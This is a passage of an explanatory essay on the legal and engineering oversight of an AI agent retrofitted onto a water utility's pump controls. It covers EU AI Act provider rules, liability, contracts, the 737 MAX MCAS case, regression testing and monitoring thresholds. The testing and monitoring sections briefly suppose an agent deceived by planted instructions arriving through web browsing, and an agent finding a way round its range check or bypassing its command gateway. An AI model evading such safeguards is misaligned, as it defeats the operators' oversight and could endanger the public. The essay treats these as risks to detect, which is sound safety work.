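The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets stricter rules for riskier uses, separates the provider of an AI system from its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the act, includes the current version of Article 25, under which a deployer or anyone else can become the provider of a high-risk system in three ways:

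1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already in use or on the market.
2. It makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk. Here the term means a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the act's requirements or alters the purpose the provider assessed.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

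The third way matters most for a retrofit because it needs no technical change to the model. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose system to build a tool for ranking job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though all it did was write instructions for someone else's model.

It is less clear who the provider is when staff drift into such a use. If a company licenses a general assistant and its recruiters begin asking it to compare candidates, nobody has decided to change the assistant's purpose. An agent may also reach a high-risk task by itself while pursuing a broader goal. Schnurr considers the third rule poorly suited to that case because it depends on a deliberate choice. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, the European Commission's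 draft guidelines would treat agents that coordinate linked actions as high-risk where those actions serve a high-risk purpose. That would help classify such agents, but it wouldn't settle who the provider is.

Responsibility is harder still to settle when several AI systems are combined. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses four systems from different vendors. One scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the score to decide how readily to sound an alarm on the ward. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients but also shifts the scores, so the alarms may become less reliable. The first vendor planned for the update and the second changed nothing, so neither has necessarily made a substantial modification, even though the risk of the hospital's combined system has changed.

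### Duties without the evidence

A company that becomes a provider under Article 25 of the AI Act needs information from the original provider. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, strengthened the company's right to that information. The original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. An original provider that fails to do so can now be fined.

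However, the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. It could therefore avoid these obligations by adding a sentence to its terms, and a customer that ignored that sentence would have a provider's duties but little of the evidence needed to meet them.

Another paragraph of Article 25 may still help that customer. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts, including AI models, to agree in writing on the information and help needed for compliance. It has no matching exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk use, and Schnurr finds it unclear whether they still have duties under it. He also finds that the company making the change has no direct duty to tell the original provider. A developer with thousands of online customers may never learn that one of them has connected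 its model to pumps.

Schnurr wants guidance that keeps routine updates outside the rules. His paper is part of a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in lighter duties. But his point about missing information would justify heavier duties on developers as much as lighter ones.

It still makes sense to put the main duty on whoever changes the purpose. The developer can't inspect every site, and the company that chooses the use can decide not to go ahead. But a company that can't get the evidence should treat that as a reason to give the AI less authority, even if the law would let it proceed.

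### Dates, and systems already in use

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain safety laws. Article 25 applies from the same dates.

The amendments also took most machinery out of this part of the act. Article 25 no longer applies to an AI system that is high-risk only because of its role in a machine. The Commission must instead add equivalent safety requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The joint procedure for machinery that Locherer and colleagues described earlier in 2026 is therefore out of date.

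Article 111 exempts high-risk AI systems that are already in use when the rules begin from the act, unless their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so if one unit was lawfully on the market in time, the supplier can keep selling identical ones. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The exemption depends on the age of the AI, not the host system, so a control system from 1998 does not exempt an agent installed on it in 2028. An owner who connects the same agent in November 2027 may avoid the high-risk rules for years, and so has a reason to rush the tests.

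### Liability when somebody is harmed

Safety rules determine who must work to prevent harm, but if someone is harmed anyway, product liability law determines who pays. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but does not have to prove that anyone was careless.

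Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is liable as its manufacturer. A change is substantial if it meets the threshold in the safety rules for that kind of product. If those rules set no threshold, a change is substantial when it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or raises the risk.

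| Law | What makes a change count | Result | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | New hazard or higher risk that requires particular kinds of protection | Manufacturer's duties | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, change to a high-risk system | Compliance affected, or assessed purpose altered | Provider's duties | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, change of purpose | A system that was not high-risk becomes high-risk | Provider's duties | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
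| Product Liability Directive | The safety rules' threshold, or else a new performance, purpose or type together with a changed hazard or higher risk | Manufacturer's liability | Products supplied after 9 December 2026 |

Someone who modifies a product can escape liability by showing that the defect lay in a part the modification did not affect. The utility's record of what its agent interacts with could therefore become evidence in court. Courts can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and may presume the product was defective if the company refuses.

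### The United States

The United States has no general rule that turns whoever modifies a product into its manufacturer. Responsibility depends on the sector. An STC holder answers for its installation, and a nuclear plant's owner answers to the regulator for changes to the plant. In other sectors, much depends on state liability law, where courts often consider whether someone substantially changed the product after it was sold.

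Federal law also says that vehicle manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses may not knowingly "make inoperative" equipment installed in a vehicle to meet a federal safety standard. A workshop that disables required brake equipment to install a self-driving kit could break this rule. But the rule does not stop owners from altering their own vehicles. It also probably did not protect the Volvo system that Uber switched off, because no federal standard required automatic emergency braking in 2018.

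Contracts fill many of the remaining gaps, often in the AI supplier's favour. OpenAI's business terms of November 2023, for example, provided the service "as is" and, with some exceptions, limited each side's total liability to what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. If a company pays $40,000 a year under such a limit and the AI causes $600,000 of damage, the company may have to cover $560,000 itself, even if the supplier is entirely at fault.

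A contractual limit on liability binds only the parties to the contract, not a neighbour whose house floods. The EU directive also bars companies from using contracts to limit what they owe an injured person.

### The water utility under European rules

Suppose the invented utility is in the EU. AI counts as high-risk under Annex III if it is intended to be used as a safety component in the water supply. The July amendments exclude AI that only assists users or improves performance in ways unrelated to safety, but include any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety.

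While the agent only answers questions about records, it is probably not a safety component. That becomes doubtful if operators start relying on it to summarise alarms. Work orders are a borderline case. A wrong order could put a crew beside a live pump, though the utility could argue that the crew's own lock protects them. An agent that changes pump settings can overflow a tank or draw dirty water into a main, so the utility should assume it is high-risk.

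Who counts as the provider may depend on how the supplier described its product, because the act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's instructions and sales material. If the supplier advertised its agent for controlling pumps, the supplier is the provider and the utility is a deployer. If the supplier sold a general office assistant and the utility connected it to the pumps, the utility becomes the provider.

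A deployer must still assign competent people to oversee the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If normal use may present a risk, the deployer must stop using the system and tell the supplier and the authorities.

The answer could be different for the same change under the machinery rules. If the agent can start a pump without warning and the only adequate protection is a new interlock built into the safety control system, the utility legally becomes the pump's manufacturer, but not if the existing locks are enough. Article 25 would probably apply either way, because the agent's high-risk status comes from its use in the water supply and not only from the pump.

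### What to put in writing

The utility can't use a contract to transfer a provider's duties to another company. Article 25 allows a contract to allocate them differently when a company only puts its name on a high-risk system, but includes no such exception for a company that modifies one or changes a system's purpose. A contract can still get the utility the information and help it needs to carry out those duties.

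| Subject | What the parties could agree |
|---|---|
| Data access | The developer discloses known failure modes and provides a test account. The control system's maker supplies its command list and limits. The integrator gives the utility a full copy of its configuration records. |
| Notice of model changes | The developer gives 60 days' notice before it changes or withdraws the model version in use. |
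| Incident reports | Each party tells the others within 24 hours about any unsafe action, including those the safeguards stopped. |
| Authority to stop | The operator on duty can disconnect the agent at any time, without permission or penalty. |
| Duty to correct | The developer handles faults in the model and the integrator handles faults in the connections. The integrator leads the investigation if the cause is in dispute, and the agent stays disconnected until the utility accepts a fix. |

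The copy of the configuration records protects the utility if the integrator goes out of business. The reporting rule goes further than the AI Act, which defines a serious incident as one that causes actual harm or disruption. An order that the gateway blocked would not meet that definition, although the developer could learn as much from it as from one that caused harm.

Ruling out a penalty matters because payment terms can undermine a safety control, as those in the Swissair supplier's contract may have done. An integrator that earns a bonus for every hour the agent runs has a reason to discourage operators from stopping the agent.

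A large AI developer may refuse to negotiate with one water utility. The AI Office, the Commission's body for AI, may publish voluntary model terms that small customers could ask for. The utility could also buy through an integrator that accepts the duties itself. But a small integrator can't promise notice of changes the developer doesn't announce, and its promise to pay is good only up to the value of its assets and insurance. If nobody will promise notice of changes, the utility should keep the agent away from the pump controls.

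The utility also needs one of its own staff, such as the chief engineer, to approve the safety case and have the power to refuse to switch the agent on. The unsafe order from the trial would go to her first, because the missing record was the utility's fault. She could require crew leaders to record a pump as unavailable before opening it, and have the integrator build the operator's check on the standby into the software.

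## Reassess when the AI's powers or the model change

If the utility's chief engineer approves the safety case, her approval covers only one version of the model, with six permitted commands and a particular set of safeguards. All of these can change within months. Boeing gave a flight control function on the 737 MAX much more authority about a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, and the two crashes that followed killed 346 people. The function was conventional software, but an AI agent can gain authority in much the same way.

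### How MCAS gained authority

The 737 dates from 1967. The MAX has larger engines than the previous model, and they sit higher and farther forward. In steep turns and near a stall, the engines made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acts when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, gets too high.

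Boeing originally designed MCAS for high-speed turns that airline pilots seldom make, and limited its stabiliser movement to 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, Boeing managers approved a version that worked at low speed and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Some increase was necessary because the stabiliser has less effect at low speed.

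MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor, so a fault in that sensor could trigger it. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control column, but if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS activated again.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond correctly to a malfunction within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, or a little over one degree in that time. At that rate, a single activation would have ended after about two seconds under the original limit, but it could last about nine under the new one. A slow response then allowed a much larger movement.

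Boeing had reason to doubt that pilots would respond within four seconds. In November 2012, before the change, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing cited this finding repeatedly in internal documents but did not tell the FAA about it, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

Boeing rated an unwanted activation as "major", two levels below catastrophic. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) notes that pilots rechecked the hazard in a simulator after the March 2016 change, and Boeing kept the rating. But the simulator tests only moved the stabiliser, and left out the stall warning and the airspeed and altitude alerts that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of any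 version that included the low-speed function. Boeing had considered high speed the critical case, and had concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one because pilots would correct each in turn.

On 29 October 2018, one sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the other. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew fully countered all but the last few. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, the sensors on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 differed by 59 degrees. The crew cut off electrical power to the stabiliser, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was already so nose-heavy that they had to keep pulling on the column. The flight data suggest they later restored the power, and the software pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

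### What the review found, and what Boeing changed

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process for changed products under 14 CFR 21.101. It found that the process worked for discrete changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, system integration or human factors.

The process covers a change and the areas it affects. It left out the angle-of-attack sensors because they were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, even though they affected MCAS. The reviewers therefore recommended that the process also cover "areas affecting a change".

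Few people knew all the relevant facts, partly because Boeing had played down how new MCAS was. In 2013 its staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, because they feared "greater certification and training impact" if they emphasised that it was new. The morning managers approved the stronger version, a Boeing pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An FAA official agreed without knowing about the change. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

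Boeing had earlier used a version of MCAS with tighter limits on a military tanker. The changes the FAA (2020) approved before the MAX returned to service restored similar limits.

| | Military tanker | MAX as certified in 2017 | MAX from November 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | At least two | One | Two, and MCAS does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repeated activation | No | Yes | Only after the angle has returned to normal |
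| Size of movement | Small enough for pilots to counter more easily | Up to 2.5 degrees each time, with no overall limit | Stops while pilots can still control the aircraft with the column |

Boeing also revised or added eight emergency procedures, and pilots had to complete new training. This time the analysis covered the whole stabiliser control function and everything connected to it. It revealed a rare computer fault that played no part in either crash but would also have required a quick response from the pilots. Boeing added a monitor that detects such faults and stops the incorrect commands they cause.

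### How an agent's authority grows

The invented utility could repeat Boeing's mistake through a small change. Its rule against leaving a site without a working pump depends on equipment records that show which pumps work. Suppose the utility later lets the agent correct spelling and fill in missing dates in those records, and nobody connects this seemingly clerical permission with the pumps. If the agent can also edit a pump's status, it can mark a dismantled standby pump as available, and the software will then let it take the main pump out of service. Asking the reviewers' question about areas affecting a change would have revealed this problem, because the rule depends on the records.

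A new tool can have the same effect. If the supplier adds web browsing to the agent, text written by strangers can reach a system that sets pump speeds. Loosening a limit also matters, because it can leave operators less time to notice a mistake. If the utility raised the rate limit on a tank's target level from 10 to 40 centimetres an hour, the six-hour change in the earlier example would take 90 minutes.

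The utility should compare each proposed change with the last configuration it fully analysed, because every change will look small if it is compared only with last month's configuration.

The comparison with MCAS is weakest for model updates. Boeing changed MCAS deliberately, and its engineers could state the change in degrees. But a supplier can replace a model without telling the utility, and no single number describes how the behaviour has changed. The newer model may be better on average but worse in some respects, as GPT-6 Astra was in AISI's simulations. Refusing every update isn't safe either, because an old model may be easier to deceive with planted instructions.

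The utility also usually has more time to respond than the pilots had. Flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, but the utility can usually disconnect its agent and have planners do the work while it investigates.

### Fixed versions, regression tests and rollback

Many AI suppliers let customers choose between a fixed version of a model and a name that always points to the newest version. The utility should choose a fixed version and record which version produced each reply. The supplier can still change the filters around the model, and the integrator can change the agent's instructions, so those need version numbers too.

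Suppliers eventually retire old versions of their models. If the utility needs seven months to test a replacement, it has to start at least seven months before the retirement date, when the replacement may not exist yet. The utility could avoid the deadline by running a downloadable model on its own computers, but it would have to maintain the computers and deal with the model's weaknesses itself.

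A regression test repeats a fixed set of cases on each new version to check that nothing has got worse. The utility's set would include every serious mistake the agent has made, planted instructions, and rare events such as burst mains. Each case needs several runs because the agent's output varies. These tests are good at detecting the return of a known fault but can easily miss a new, rare one. If the new version makes an unsafe error in 1 task in 1,000, a set of 500 typical cases has only a 39% chance of revealing it.

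The utility can find more by comparing the two versions. Suppose it replays the last quarter's 12,500 tasks, and the two versions produce different orders for 250 of them. A planner who spends three minutes on each can check those 250 in 12.5 hours, while checking every order would take 625 hours. The comparison misses any mistake that both versions make.

How much else the utility has to repeat depends on what has changed.

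| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New command, tool or source of data | Tracing and hazard analysis, including combinations with existing commands |
| Wider range or faster rate limit | Tests of the fallback and trip from the new worst case, and exercises with operators |
| New model version | Regression tests, the comparison with the old version, then a period alongside the planners |
| New wording in the agent's instructions | Regression tests |
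| Less human review | The estimate of how many unsafe actions get past the remaining safeguards |
| Change to the old system | The assumption register, and tests of any safeguard that relies on the changed part |

If a new version causes trouble, the utility can roll back to the last approved one. Restoring only the code can make things worse, as it did at Knight Capital, so the utility has to restore the model, instructions, permissions and gateway rules together, and check any work the newer version left unfinished.

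Once the supplier has retired the old version, the utility can roll back only by having people do the work again, which it can't do if it has let its planners go. At 137 tasks a day and ten minutes a task, that is about 23 hours of work a day, or three planners on eight-hour shifts.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA has a way to avoid a new review for every update to an AI medical device. The maker can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the FDA approves a limited set of future changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts, which the current edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), keeps:

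- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the device should have afterwards.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks set in advance, and release the update.
- The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and how the maker will control the risks.

The maker can release a change without asking the FDA again if the change is in the plan and passes its tests. A significant change that is outside the plan or fails its tests will probably need a new submission. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a small number of specific changes, each linked to its own test, and all of them must stay within the device's intended use. Retraining on more data of the same kind can qualify, and so can accepting images from another make of scanner. The FDA will also consider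 automatic updates, and suggests that makers set clear boundaries for them. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has authorised plans through all three of its approval routes for such devices.

A plan like this would seldom fit an update to a general-purpose model. A company that makes AI for a scanner chooses the training data and knows what it is trying to improve, but one that builds on somebody else's language model usually learns about an update when the supplier announces it. The update can also affect every task at once. The company could propose to accept any later version that passes its tests, but the FDA wants a description of the change as well as the tests. The tests would also have to catch every harmful difference, which regression tests can't do.

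A plan might work if the model has a narrow job with few possible answers. Suppose a model only sorts technicians' notes into ten categories, and a conventional program rejects any other output. The company could test each new version on 10,000 notes with known categories that it never shows the supplier, and set a separate pass mark for urgent faults. Nobody could say exactly how a new version differed internally, but the program would still accept only the ten categories. An agent that can combine several commands in any order is too open-ended for such a plan.

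The FDA doesn't regulate water supply, but the utility could write a similar plan for its own approvals. The plan could let staff tighten limits, or extend the agent to sites with the same pumps and controls, if each change passes a predefined test. New commands, looser limits and new model versions would still go to the chief engineer for approval.

### What frequent updates cost

Suppose the supplier replaces the model every three months. The utility's agent completes 12,500 tasks in that time, and if none goes wrong, the rule of three supports the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 4,200. The count then starts again with the next version, so no version would last the seven months needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. Even a version that lasted a year would spend seven months on trial and five in approved use.

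Ten utilities that pooled their results could collect 125,000 tasks in three months, enough to support a claim that the rate is below about 1 in 42,000. But their records, permissions and instructions would differ, so the pooled results would be better evidence about the model than about any one installation.

The utility might also want to count some of the evidence from earlier versions. Suppose it counts each task under the previous version as a fraction *w* of a task under the current one, each task under the version before that as *w*², and so on. If there are no failures, the total at the end of each quarter approaches 12,500 ÷ (1 − *w*) tasks.

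| Value of *w* | Equivalent tasks | Failure rate below about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,500 | 1 in 4,200 |
| 0.2 | 15,600 | 1 in 5,200 |
| 0.5 | 25,000 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 0.58 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The utility would therefore have to give old evidence almost 60% of the weight of new evidence, and nobody knows how to justify that figure. The right weight could be close to zero if the supplier trained the new version differently. Boeing made a similar mistake when it carried over assumptions from earlier aircraft about how crews would respond to a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that MCAS had made those assumptions invalid in some conditions, and that Boeing had not formally revalidated them.

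Evidence about the safeguards carries over much better. The float trip works the same way whichever model chose the water level. Suppose the utility has shown only that fewer than 1 in 4,200 tasks, or 12 a year, lead to an unsafe setting that gets past the other safeguards. If the float fails one time in 100, independently of the cause of the unsafe setting, a tank would overflow at most about once in eight years. A second independent trip would make overflows rarer still, and the next model update wouldn't undo that improvement. Work orders have no equivalent of the float, so frequent updates are a stronger reason to keep requiring a person's approval for them.

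### What to monitor, and when to stop the AI

Accidents should be too rare to reveal that an agent is getting worse, so the utility needs to monitor more frequent events. In the earlier example, the range check blocked 90 unsafe settings a year, or between one and two a week. If these blocks occur independently, seven or more in one week would happen by chance only about once in nine years. A month with none would be even rarer, and could mean either that the model has improved or that the agent has found a way round the check.

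The thresholds below are illustrative, and the utility would set its own before switching the agent on.

| Reading | Investigate | Stop the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Settings blocked by the range check | Five in a week, or none in a month | Seven in a week |
| Unsafe actions that get past the safeguards | One | Three in a month, or one that could have injured somebody |
| Model version, tools and permissions | A change announced by the supplier | Any difference from the approved list |
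| Use of the old system | A forbidden command that the gateway rejects | Any command that bypasses the gateway |
| Planted errors caught by reviewers | Fewer than 80% | Fewer than 50% |
| Tank gauge compared with an estimate from pump running time | A difference of 10 centimetres | A difference of 30 centimetres |
| Float trip | A failed test | Any activation while the agent sets the levels |

Comparing the gauge with the running time serves the same purpose as the second sensor on the MAX. It can show that the agent is acting on bad information before the agent does anything visibly wrong.

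If a program can take the reading, it should also stop the agent without waiting for a person, because people may overlook a warning, as Knight Capital's staff did. Stopping the agent has to return control of the pumps to their old level switches.

The hardest case is a failure that somebody catches in time. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had the same sensor fault on the same aircraft. According to the NTSB, they switched off the automatic stabiliser movements and landed safely, and the captain reported several of the warnings to an engineer. The aircraft took off again with the fault still there and crashed. The FAA then ordered pilots to follow a revised procedure but let the MAX keep flying with MCAS unchanged until the second crash. If an operator at the utility stops a dangerous order at the last moment, the agent should stay disconnected until somebody has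 found the cause and the chief engineer has approved the fix.
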